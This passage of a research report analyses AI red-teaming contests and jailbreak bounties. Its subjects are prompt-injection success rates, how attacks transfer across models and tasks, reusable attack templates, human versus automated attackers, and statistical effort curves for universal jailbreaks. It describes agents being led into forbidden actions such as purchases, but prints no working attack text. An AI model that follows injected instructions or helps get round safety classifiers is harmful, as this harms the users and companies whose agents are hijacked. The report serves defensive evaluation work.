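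These rates alone don't give the chance that one attacker succeeds, because attempts may not be independent. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5% of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and more than 99% in 1,000.

The results for individual scenarios show that this calculation is unreliable. In the main part of the contest, Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, participants should have failed completely on about seven scenarios, but they failed on 24. They may have neglected some of these, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others. An attacker who can choose any target will succeed far sooner than one who needs a particular agent to take a particular action.

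### How attacks carry over to other models and tasks

In both contests, attacks that worked on strong models usually worked on weaker ones too, while the reverse was much less common. Dziemian and colleagues measured this by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Of these, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. In the agent challenge, models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses.

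Testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones therefore can't show that it is secure. When someone breaks the strongest model in a contest, the developers of the other models have reason to check theirs.

An attack that succeeds once may fail when repeated against the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, the success rate was at least 50% but well below 100%. They judged each attack only once during the contest, so some of the 8,648 successes may have depended on luck.

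Attacks also carried over between tasks. The organisers of the agent challenge looked for groups of successful attacks with nearly the same wording. They tested one template in which the attacker only had to replace the harmful request. It worked on 58% of behaviours with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 33% with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In the later contest, the most widely used template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant wrote all 63 attacks based on that template.

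### Why these are not universal jailbreaks

The researchers call such templates "universal" in a different sense from classifier bounties, because a template can work across several tasks and models without working on most tasks for any one model. Even the 58% on Gemini 1.5 Flash is below FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

The 21 scenarios and nine models make 189 possible pairs, and the 63 successful attacks can cover at most a third of them. The template might have worked on other pairs if someone had tried it, but the published count does not show that it did.

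The individual successes also differ. When an agent makes a forbidden purchase, a program can usually confirm it by checking which tool the agent used, and the attacker may need no further help. An expert who breaks an agent in an afternoon has therefore not done the same thing as one who finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, and the two times should not appear on the same scale.

Dziemian and colleagues also asked developers to turn off any classifiers and filters that normally protect their models, and ran most models without step-by-step reasoning. Their results are evidence about how well developers had trained the models themselves to resist attacks, and could overstate how often the same attacks would work on a finished product. Participants also saw the conversation up to the point of the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers often lack this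 information.

Successful attacks can still do harm, since a thief may need an agent to make only one payment. A success rate of 0.5% is a concern for a company whose agent reads thousands of emails a day, even if no attack is universal.

### People against automated attacks

As part of a study of 12 published defences, Nasr and colleagues compared participants in a human contest with an automated attack. Sander Schulhoff and Michael Ilie of HackAPrompt organised the contest, in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges were all based on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks in which an agent handles things like email and travel bookings. Participants wrote indirect injections, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and learned immediately whether they had succeeded, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

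The automated attack used a language model to rewrite promising injections repeatedly, with up to 800 queries per scenario. It succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that people also attempted, while at least one person succeeded in each.

The 100% is the combined result of a crowd, though, while the 69% comes from a single run of the automated attack. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, there would be a 99% chance that at least one succeeded. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that the automated attack would do much better with several independent runs.

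They also compared the program with the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. This is a fairer comparison, but it depends on three volunteers who did not put the same effort into every scenario.

The curve of success against queries has the same problem. It counts a scenario as broken once any participant has succeeded within a given number of queries, and the best participant needed as few as 50. That is fewer than the program's 800, but the crowd as a whole may have used far more. If 200 people had each made 50 queries, for example, they would have made 10,000 in total.

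Success rates per submission can be misleading, as the contest's results show. For five of the defences, Nasr and colleagues set the same task with and without the defence, usually on six models. In 17 of these 30 comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard, a detector that checks for injections.

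The detector probably did not make the model weaker. Participants earned more points for shorter attacks, so anyone who found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of it. A few successful participants who kept submitting could raise the success rate on one version of a task. The number of people who succeeded, and how many attempts each needed to succeed, would have been a better test of the defences.

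The claim that people broke everything also depends on the definition of success. For one travel task, the contest tables list a 0.0% success rate against GPT-5, both with and without a detector. The contest required the agent to finish the user's task as well as the attacker's, whereas the main results count only the attacker's. The looser rule may explain the difference, or a few successes may have been rounded down to zero.

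By July 2026, the advantage seemed to have shifted from human red-teamers to automated attacks. OpenAI had trained an attack model, GPT-Red, by having it compete against models that learned to resist it. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a trial on a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target and scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

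The 13% figure for humans can't be the share of all scenarios in which anyone succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues kept 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with no more than nine for any scenario, so people must have beaten it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or almost a third. The 13% may come from a harder subset of scenarios, or it may be the success rate of a typical person or attempt. If so, the comparison favours the program, just as the comparison between a crowd and a single run favoured people.

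Even so, the gap is large, and assuming that people still find more than the best automated attackers do would be risky. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private and trained it with as much compute as some of its largest projects of this kind, so few outsiders could do the same. The result also concerns indirect injection, where a program can check success instantly, so it is weaker evidence about universal jailbreaks, which take longer to grade.

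### The relaunched arena

Gray Swan has repeated the indirect injection contest regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection AI, lists rounds in late 2025, in the first quarter of 2026, and in April, June, July and August. Repeating the contest lets the organisers replace old scenarios and test new models. But unless each round keeps some of the old models and scenarios, it is harder to tell whether a lower success rate comes from better models or harder scenarios.

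In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its redesigned arena with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, and that new scenarios were to appear each week until 2 November. Participants attacked agents inside the software that companies use to run them in real products, which should make the results more relevant to customers than those of a contest with the filters turned off. But when an attack fails in this setup, it is harder to tell whether the model or the surrounding software stopped it.

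Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the arena's community had grown to about 15,000 people, measured by membership of its online chat group. In December, Gray Swan (2026) referred to more than 23,000 red-teamers. Neither figure is the number of people attacking a given model, and only 464 took part in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

Gray Swan also uses lessons from the arena to build fixed tests, and in December it published results for many models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*, an Albanian news report, gives prompt injection success rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Such figures are useful for ranking models but are not comparable with rates from a live contest, which also count attempts that failed against every model. When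 Dziemian and colleagues replayed their selection of successful attacks, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5% to 45%.

### What each contest can measure

The arena's first contest, in September 2024, came closest to measuring how long jailbreaks take. Dziemian announced $40,000 in prizes for jailbreaking as many models as possible, as quickly as possible. Fredrikson recalled two years later that some open-source models were jailbroken within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but usually no more than about a day. He doesn't distinguish hours worked from elapsed time, and his estimates cover any successful jailbreak, universal or not.

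Success per person is also hard to find. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the 50 busiest participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. They must have made nearly 4,800 attempts each, while the other 414 people averaged about 80, so the overall average of 585 is not typical of either group.

Organisers could publish much better figures from the logs they already have. Gray Swan forbids people to register more than once, so each account should correspond to one person. According to Gray Swan's *agent red teaming*, the 2025 challenge paid $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to score a break, so the company had to identify people's first successes. It could report the attempts and active hours before each first success, and the totals for everyone who never succeeded.

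The table compares what the published results of six contests provide.

| Contest | Success per attempt | Success per person | Time to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML capture-the-flag, 2024 | Needs the labelled chats | 35 of 163 registered teams broke at least one defence | Scoring counted attempts, not hours |
| First arena contest, 2024 | No | No | Minutes to about a day, from memory |
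| Agent challenge, 2025 | 3.4%, or 12.7% per session | Only an average of 31 successes each | No |
| Contest on published defences, 2025 | 0% to 43.7% of submissions, depending on the model and task | 75% of 29 scenarios for the best of three people | In queries, not hours |
| Indirect injection contest, late 2025 | 3.2%, or 12.8% of submissions | Only the share of activity from the busiest people | No |
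| Stormrae's contest, 2026 | About 0.008% | 5 of 14,959 people | No |

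## How participants, rewards and rules change the result

Two programmes could test identical safeguards and publish very different results because one attracted better attackers, paid for a different kind of success or gave participants more help. None of the programmes described so far randomly varied one of these factors while keeping the others fixed, so readers have to infer their effects from how each programme worked, from changes between rounds, and from research on software bug bounties, where economists have much more data.

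### Who takes part

Anthropic invited about half of the 800 people who applied to its 2024 bounty. Applicants described their experience with jailbreaking and answered open-ended questions. Sharma and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest scorers. Six people joined by other routes. Most invitees said they had jailbroken models before, and some were full-time bug-bounty hunters.

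This screening probably raised the average skill of participants, but it admitted half of the applicants, so it was not very selective. It also favoured people who write good applications, and they may not be the people who find good attacks. An organiser could check this by comparing each participant's application score with the number of questions they later got the model to answer. Screening for ethics is sensible when a successful participant will have a working jailbreak, but it makes the group less like the criminals the safeguards have to stop.

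Of the 405 people invited, 183 became active, and they worked for an average of about 26 hours each. In the open demo of February 2025, the 339 people in the headline count averaged 11 hours. The finders of the four universal jailbreaks in a later Anthropic system reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The systems were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many participants in both programmes stopped before they had time to develop a universal attack.

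Averages also hide how unevenly people work. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, about a tenth of the participants accounted for 88% of the activity. If the 2024 bounty was as uneven, about 20 people worked for some 200 hours each, and the other 163 for three or four hours each. The published figures would not show that only about 20 people had tested the system seriously.

The best evidence that participants matter comes from tests of Anthropic's two-stage classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report that outside experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks, while bounty participants found only partial attacks. "None found" therefore means only that a particular group found no universal jailbreak with the tools and time it had. The result doesn't separate the effects of skill, tools and effort, so an organiser can't tell from it which of these the bounty lacked.

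### Why newcomers find what others missed

Software companies have run bounties for much longer than AI developers, and their records suggest that the number of people matters as well as the number of hours. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed the rewards paid by 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The number of bugs found in a programme was proportional to the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs.

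Individual researchers had quickly diminishing returns within a bug bounty programme. The more bugs a person had found in one programme, the less likely they were to find another, and the rewards did not grow fast enough to compensate. In the model that Maillart and colleagues fitted, the expected payoff fell by about 27% each time the number of bugs doubled. Across all programmes, the expected payoff rose slightly, so researchers had a reason to move to a new programme instead of continuing to search an old one.

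Maillart and colleagues explain this pattern using an earlier theory of software testing. People have different skills and habits, so each person uses the software differently and finds some bugs that others would miss. Once a person has found most of the bugs that their approach can reveal, the rest become much harder for them to find, but a newcomer with a different approach may find some of those easily. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise organisers to put more effort into recruiting new people than into keeping those who have already done well.

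The data from Maillart and colleagues fit this explanation but do not prove it. Software with many bugs, or a company that pays well, would attract more researchers and yield more discoveries even if all researchers thought alike. The data also do not include the time people spent, so they cannot show whether someone who stopped after three bugs had run out of ideas or had simply stopped looking.

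Research on web browsers also suggests that a different group of people would find a substantially different set of vulnerabilities. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 31,000 security reports for Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. A second person independently reported between 4% and 12% of vulnerabilities, depending on the browser and on whether the release was a stable or a development version. Developers took between 12 and 103 days on average to fix a vulnerability, which limited the time for a second discovery.

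Atefi and colleagues also found that outside bug hunters, the companies' own teams and attackers tended to find or exploit different types of vulnerability. Bug hunters in a bounty program can therefore find vulnerabilities that internal teams miss, but still overlook some that attackers would exploit.

It is reasonable to expect something similar with jailbreaks, but a browser contains thousands of separate faults, each of which can earn a bounty, while a universal jailbreak is a single method that has to work on nearly every question. Developing a promising idea into one may take days, and newcomers with the right idea may leave before they can make it work. To get new ideas and the time to develop them, an organiser could recruit new people for each round and pay those with promising partial attacks to continue.

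A few quiet months in a permanent bounty, such as those that Anthropic and OpenAI now run, may mean that participants have lost interest or gone elsewhere, not that the safeguards have improved. In the HackerOne software programmes, discoveries usually peaked within weeks of the launch and then declined. By the time a programme was ten times as old, the typical rate had fallen to about 40% of its earlier level. New programmes also drew people away. In the simplest version of the analysis, each additional programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Publishing the number of active participants each month would help readers tell whether a drop in reports reflects less participation or better safeguards.

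### What the money rewards

Excluding survey fees, the 2024 bounty paid about $92,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or roughly $19 an hour. The open demo paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours, or about $15 an hour, and all of it went to the four successful entries. These are averages across people with very different results. Participants may also have enjoyed the challenge or wanted recognition, but a professional who expected to earn the average would have had a good financial reason to work on something else.

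The best evidence on the effect of higher rewards comes from Google. In July 2024 the company raised the top reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010, after about a decade without major changes. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. The average reward per bug rose by 177%, but the number of bugs per month by only 37%. At that rate, doubling the rewards would produce about 20% more bugs.

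The number of the most valuable bugs rose much more. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. The published averages imply that researchers found about six bugs in Google's most sensitive systems in the 18 months before the reward increase and about 20 in the six months after it. The number of newcomers per month hardly changed, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Existing participants also found more of the most valuable bugs.

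Wang and colleagues tested statistically for a sudden jump in July 2024. They found no clear jump in the total number of bugs, but did find one for the most sensitive systems. Other Google programmes that had not raised their rewards showed no significant increase, which makes a general rise in bug hunting a less likely explanation. The cause remains uncertain because the number of bugs available to find may have changed, and the counts of the most valuable ones are small.

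If jailbreak bounties work in the same way, a larger prize will change who takes part and what they attempt more than how many people take part. Universal jailbreaks, like Google's most valuable bugs, are rare and take a lot of work. A bounty with a modest top prize could therefore draw thousands of hours from enthusiasts without attracting the few people most likely to succeed. Anthropic's increase from $25,000 to $35,000 was proportionally much smaller than Google's, so it may not have made much difference.

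In Anthropic's later rounds, Cunningham and colleagues multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each answer that reached 75% of an unguarded model's detail. This bonus may have given participants little reason to improve an answer that already passed. A participant with a $10,000 attack would have earned another $500 for improving one answer to that level. Depending on how long this took, looking for another attack may still have been more profitable.

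Those rounds also shifted pay from partial attacks towards universal ones. This probably discouraged reports of weaker attacks and encouraged people to keep working on attacks that already got answers to most of the questions.

Anthropic announced prizes for the open demo on the third day. Anyone who tried it earlier was working for interest or reputation, and some may never have learned about the money. A total for the whole week therefore combines hours worked under two incentives. Reporting the hours before and after the announcement separately would show how much the prizes increased participation.

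### Rules that help or hinder attackers

Most of the published rules give participants advantages over a real attacker, but some take away options that a real attacker would have.

| Rule | Effect on participants | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from a grader | Helps | They learn whether an answer is detailed enough without having to test it |
| A second submission | Helps | They can concentrate on the questions that failed |
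| Sample questions with rubrics | Helps | They can see what a passing answer contains |
| A description of the architecture | Helps | They know which components they have to get past |
| Unchanged safeguards | Helps | A partial attack keeps working while they improve it |
| No bans for blocked queries | Helps | They can fail hundreds of times on one account |
| Secrecy between competitors | Hinders | They cannot build on each other's partial attacks |
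| A fixed end date | Hinders | They have to abandon attacks that need more time |
| A ban on automated tools | Hinders | They cannot test thousands of variations quickly |

These effects follow from the rules, but nobody has measured their size, so counting the rows can't establish that a programme is easier than a real attack. For example, feedback can raise the number of passing answers without making the attacks more dangerous, because it also teaches participants what satisfies the grader.

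The advantage of knowing the architecture also shrinks over time. In 2024 the participants learned about a design that outsiders would not have known. Anthropic later published papers describing the general approach, though not every detail of the system in use.

The lack of bans may be a bigger advantage. Cunningham and colleagues counted only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so the 198,000 attempts on the production system must include at least 9,900 refusals. Any of these could have drawn attention to a real attacker's account. A criminal could spread the attempts over many accounts, so bans would probably hinder amateurs more than organised groups.

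Secrecy makes it harder for participants to build on each other's work, which adds to the repetition in the pooled hours. Anthropic and OpenAI require non-disclosure agreements for their private bounties, and a prize for the first success gives competitors another reason not to share ideas. Outside a bounty, people can post partial jailbreaks online for others to improve. A two-person team found the universal jailbreak in the 2025 demo, which fits the idea that collaboration helps, but it is only one case.

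### How instructions and assignments affect results

Cunningham and colleagues say that giving participants sample questions and rubrics made red-teaming much more efficient and improved the submissions, but they publish no figures. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a controlled test, using AI attackers, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used people. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and the time allowed from 30 minutes to two weeks.

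The researchers then took the instructions from five real human red-teaming exercises and rewrote each set to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. One language model followed all 45 versions to attack five target models, producing almost 21,000 usable results. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%).

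The association with examples agrees with Anthropic's experience, but Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove the examples themselves. Only some of the five original texts had them, so another difference between the texts could explain the gap. They did vary how precisely the instructions named the harm. On the most heavily guarded target, attacks related to physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only the general category, but about 5% when they named something more specific. People may respond differently from a language model, which can refuse an instruction or copy an example too closely. Still, the results give organisers a good reason to publish, or at least describe, their instructions.

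Organisers also decide whether participants choose their own targets. In an open arena, people can avoid the hardest ones, which then receive little testing. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which 127 paid workers in the United States each attacked ten assigned combinations of a system and a task. Most combinations had 17 attackers and a bounty of $510, or $30 for each person assigned. The success rate was 36.2% against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against a version trained to prioritise more trusted instructions. Adding a monitor that checked the trained version's output reduced the rate to 7.1%.

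People made more attempts per task on the two stronger systems. *IH-Challenge* treats this as a sign of greater effort, but it could also be because people stopped once they succeeded, which would happen sooner on the weaker system. Either way, the stronger systems did not look better merely because people attacked them less, which is a risk when participants choose their own targets.

Random assignment would also let an organiser measure the effect of a rule. When people join a bounty, the organiser could randomly give half of them immediate feedback from the grader and make the other half wait until the end. The 2024 bounty would have had about 90 active people in each half, probably too few to produce enough universal jailbreaks to compare. But the organiser could compare how many questions each person got the model to answer and how many hours they worked. The same method would work for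 sample questions or a larger prize, if the organiser changed only one of them at a time and told participants about the experiment in advance.

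## From tallies to an effort curve

An effort curve gives the probability that an attacker has succeeded after a given amount of effort. A curve for universal jailbreaks might show, for example, that a skilled amateur has a 2% chance after 20 hours and a 30% chance after 200. None of the programmes described so far has published one, but some of their totals limit what the curve could look like.

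In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) proposed measuring a computer system's security as the probability that an attacker fails to breach it with a given amount of effort. They adapted this from reliability engineering, which studies how long a machine runs before it fails. They replaced running time with effort because a system's resistance to attack can't be judged from hours when nobody is attacking it. Ideally, effort would include skill and money as well as time, but they found no way to combine these into one number. A practical alternative is to measure effort in hours and draw separate curves for novices and experts.

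### Participants who stop early

Most red-teamers give up or run out of time before they succeed. Statisticians call these participants censored, because the data give only a lower limit on the time they needed. Someone who stops after 12 hours might have succeeded with one more hour, or might never have succeeded.

Suppose six people attack the same system and stop after 5, 12, 20, 25, 30 and 40 hours. Those who stop at 20 and 30 hours have each found a universal jailbreak. The other four have not, so their times are censored. An analyst could summarise this result in at least three ways.

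| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finders' mean | (20 + 30) ÷ 2 | 25 hours |
| Pooled hours per success | 132 ÷ 2 | 66 hours |
| Kaplan–Meier median | First time by which the estimated chance of success is at least half | 30 hours |

The Kaplan–Meier method is common in medical research, where some patients leave a study before it ends. Its estimate at each success uses only the people still working then. Four people were still working at 20 hours and one of them succeeded, so the estimated chance of getting past 20 hours without a jailbreak is 75%. Two were still working at 30 hours and one succeeded, which halves that chance to 37.5%. The estimated chance of success by 30 hours is therefore 62.5%.

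With so few people, this estimate is very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of success by 30 hours runs from about 19% to 99%.

The method also assumes that the people who stopped had the same prospects as those who continued. In a bounty, people often leave because they are making no progress. If none of the censored participants would ever have succeeded, the chance of success by 30 hours would be two in six, or 33%. If everyone who left before 30 hours had been about to succeed, it would be five in six, or 83%.

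Published results measure effort differently, often without a clear warning that the figures are not comparable. Cunningham and colleagues report a finders' mean of 27 hours for universal jailbreaks of their oldest system. Anthropic's bounty totals are pooled hours. UK AISI's times appear to come from experts who kept working until they succeeded, so no times would be censored. For the six invented participants, one report could truthfully give 25 hours and another 66.

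### What a constant rate would imply

The simplest effort curve assumes that every hour of work has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, no matter who does it or how long they have already worked. If there is one success per M hours on average, the chance that an attacker has succeeded after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/M). The best estimate of M is the total hours divided by the number of successes, which is 66 for the six participants. Half of attackers would then succeed within about 46 hours, compared with the Kaplan–Meier median of 30.

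This model makes it possible to interpret a programme that found no universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants in Anthropic's 2024 bounty worked 4,720 hours without finding one. If the true rate were one per 1,575 hours, participants would have found three on average, with a 5% chance of finding none. The result rules out higher rates at the 95% level but is compatible with any lower rate. This limit depends on the estimated hours, and would be one per 1,080 hours at the bottom of the estimate's confidence interval and one per 2,480 at the top.

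As a rule of thumb, N hours without a universal jailbreak rule out rates above one per N/3 hours. An organiser who wants to rule out a rate above one per 1,000 hours therefore needs about 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's production classifiers withstood 1,736 hours of attacks, which rules out only rates above one per 580 hours. This limit is weaker than the one for the 2024 prototype only because people spent less time attacking the newer system.

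The open demo of February 2025 had one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. With only one success, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from one per 664 hours to one per about 146,000 hours.

These two results do not show that the prototype was stronger than the system in the demo. The demo accounted for 44% of the combined 8,420 hours, so if the systems were equally strong, a single success would have had a 44% chance of occurring there.

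The comparison looks different if success means getting answers to every question by any method. Four participants did this in the demo, while no report in the bounty answered all ten questions. If the two tasks were equally hard, the chance that all four successes would occur in the demo would be about 4%. But the bounty had ten questions instead of eight and covered more types of weapon, which could explain the difference even if the classifiers were equally strong.

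The bounty results also put an upper limit on a participant's chance of success without assuming a constant rate. Suppose for simplicity that all 183 active participants worked the average of 26 hours. Since none succeeded, the chance that a similar participant succeeds within 26 hours is at most 1.6%, with 95% confidence. If the success rate were constant and at this upper limit, someone who worked for 260 hours would have about a 15% chance. But nobody in this simplified bounty worked that long, so the 15% depends entirely on the assumption of a constant rate.

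### Do the newer classifiers perform better?

Cunningham and colleagues compare their systems by high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. Participants found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the oldest system and one in 198,000 on the production system, so the oldest system's rate was 3.7 times as high. Chance could explain this difference.

To test this, suppose that a vulnerability was equally hard to find in both systems. About 22% of the combined attempts were on the production system, so each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of turning up there, for an average of about three. The chance of one or none is about 15%. This is the test's one-sided p-value, and it is above the 5% threshold that researchers usually use for statistical significance.

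The 95% confidence interval allows the production system's true discovery rate to be anywhere from less than a hundredth of the older system's to 80% higher. Anthropic would have needed about 95,000 more attempts on the production system without another discovery to reach the 5% threshold.

The evidence for the exchange classifier is weaker still. Cunningham and colleagues report 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt than on the oldest system, but the same test gives a p-value of about 0.25 for that difference and about 0.5 for the difference between the two-stage and production systems.

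Combining the three newer systems gives a firmer result. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and the p-value for the comparison with the oldest system is about 0.045. All three check the answer in the context of the question, and the result is some evidence that this helps. But Anthropic changed the questions and rewards partway through these tests, which may have affected the result.

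All of these calculations treat attempts as independent, but they are not. Someone who finds one way past a classifier can often adapt it into a second or third report. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how many people found the 13 vulnerabilities. If only six people found them, each using one basic idea, a fairer comparison with the production system would be six discoveries against one. The p-value would then rise from 0.15 to about 0.5.

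The observed rates suggest that the production system is harder to break, but there were too few discoveries to show by how much.

### Why 1,736 pooled hours and 30 finder's hours can both be right

The finder of the one high-risk vulnerability in the production system reported spending 30 hours on it, while all participants together spent 1,736 hours, 58 times as many. If attackers found such vulnerabilities at a constant rate of one per 1,736 hours, someone who worked for 30 hours would have a 1.7% chance of success. A typical attacker should therefore expect to need much longer than the finder did.

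Finders' times can also look short because most people stop early. If everyone in a programme works for 60 hours unless they succeed first, and the rate is one success per 600 hours, about 10% of participants succeed, after an average of 29.5 hours. If the safeguards were ten times as strong, only 1% would succeed, but they would still take an average of about 30 hours. When success is rare, the finders' average mostly reflects how long people were willing to work.

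The same problem affects comparisons between systems. The universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four in the older system. Stronger safeguards could explain the difference, but so could a more persistent participant. To tell these explanations apart, a reader needs to know how many other people spent 100 hours on each system.

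The person who found the vulnerability in the production system may also have been unusually skilled. If so, they might find a similar one in another 30 hours, although the group averaged one per 1,736 hours. One discovery isn't enough to tell skill from luck. An organiser that runs several rounds could check whether the people who succeed in one round tend to succeed in the next.

### Why the rate may change

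The assumption of a constant rate is convenient but doubtful, because people learn as they work. After 20 hours, an attacker may know which kinds of wording the classifier blocks, so the next hour is more likely to produce a jailbreak than the first.

The easiest attacks tend to come first. A red-teamer starts with methods that have worked elsewhere, and if they all fail, the remaining ideas are less promising. Maillart and colleagues found something similar in software bounties, where a researcher's chance of finding another bug fell with each one they found.

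A universal jailbreak also has several stages. The attacker has to get a request past the safeguards, obtain a detailed answer, and then extend the method to the other questions. Even if attackers complete each stage at a constant rate, their chance of finishing in the next few minutes is low at first and rises later, because someone who has just started still has every stage left to complete. If one question is much harder than the rest, the attacker may pass the others quickly and then spend most of the time on that one. This probably happened to some participants in the 2024 bounty, since its questions differed so much in difficulty.

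The table shows how much these assumptions matter. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen person has succeeded under three invented models.

| Hours worked | Constant rate of one success per 80 hours | Eight stages averaging ten hours each | One person in five can succeed, in ten hours on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 13% | 0.002% | 13% |
| 80 | 63% | 55% | 20% |
| 160 | 86% | 99% | 20% |

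After 11 hours, the constant-rate model and the model with one capable person in five give the same result. After 160 hours, the constant-rate model predicts that most people will have succeeded, while the other predicts that most never will. An organiser whose participants all left after 11 hours could not tell which model was right.

Differences in skill can make a group's success rate fall even if nobody gets worse. In the last model, the group starts with an average of one success per 50 hours of work. By 30 hours, 95% of the capable people have succeeded and left, and the rate among those still working has fallen to about one per 800 hours. A developer could mistake this drop for evidence that few vulnerabilities remain, when it happened because most of the capable attackers had left.

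A group's rate might also look constant because learning raises it about as much as the departure of the best people lowers it. The constant-rate model would then fit the group's results but poorly predict what one person could do with more time.

### The late successes in the open demo

All four people or teams who passed every level of the February 2025 demo did so in the last two days of the seven-day contest. If each had been equally likely to finish on any day, the chance of this would be (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. The timing seems to be evidence that attackers become more likely to succeed as they learn, but there are other explanations.

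Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day, and leaving out the two days before that raises the chance to (2/5)⁴, or 2.6%. The sixth and seventh days were also a Saturday and a Sunday, when people with jobs have more time. If participants worked twice as many hours on each of those days as on each of the three weekdays before them, the chance would be about 11%, and the result would not be very surprising.

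The format also made early finishes unlikely, because participants had to pass the eight levels in order. This would delay the winners even if nothing they learned on one level helped with the next. One of the four successful entries came from a team of two, who could do more work per day than one person.

Attackers probably did learn to some extent, helped by Anthropic's unchanged classifiers and immediate grading. Even if learning explains the late successes, the same increase might not occur in normal use, where attackers have neither advantage.

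Anthropic could test these explanations with its logs. If the hours worked rose as sharply as the number of winners, the success rate per hour may not have changed. If the hours stayed steady, learning or the sequence of levels would be a better explanation, and the times when each winner passed each level would help distinguish between those two.

### Why 339 people are not one persistent attacker

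The demo's 3,700 hours came from 339 people who worked an average of 11 hours each. One person working full time would need nearly two years to put in as many hours. If the rate of discovery per hour were constant, the group and the single person would have the same chance of finding a universal jailbreak, because only the total hours would matter. Under other assumptions, their chances could be very different.

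Suppose a jailbreak takes eight stages that average ten hours each, as in the table. If 339 people each work alone for 11 hours, there is less than a 1% chance that any of them finishes. One person who works for 160 hours has a 99% chance of finishing, in less than a twentieth of the group's total hours. So a large programme in which everyone leaves early could find nothing in a system that a determined person could break in a month.

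Suppose instead that success depends on an unusual idea. One of the 339 people has it and can use it within 11 hours, and the others would never think of it. The crowd will find the jailbreak, but a person picked at random from it would have only a 0.3% chance of finding it, even with 3,700 hours. In this case, the crowd is a much tougher test than a single persistent attacker.

The truth is probably in between, since a universal jailbreak seems to need both a good idea and time to develop it. The hours that the most persistent participants spent would be the most useful evidence, but Anthropic did not publish them separately.

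### Experiments with human intruders

In the 1990s, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden timed people breaking into computers. Olovsson and colleagues describe a pilot in which 13 students, all near the end of a computer engineering degree, attacked a network of 22 workstations over seven weeks. The students recorded their hours and what they achieved. They submitted almost half of their reports in the first few days, and about two thirds of their methods were standard, relying on known weaknesses or existing software.

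Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to propose that attackers go through three phases:

1. In the learning phase, the attacker is getting to know the system and has a small chance of success. *Security intrusion process* (1997), which sets out the same hypothesis, attributes any breach at this stage to luck.
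2. In the standard attack phase, the attacker tries known methods and has a much higher chance of success.
3. In the innovative attack phase, the known methods have run out and the attacker has to invent new ones. The chance of success is small again.

During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as a constant rate would produce. This is the best evidence from human attackers for the constant-rate model, but it applies only to the phase in which people used known methods.

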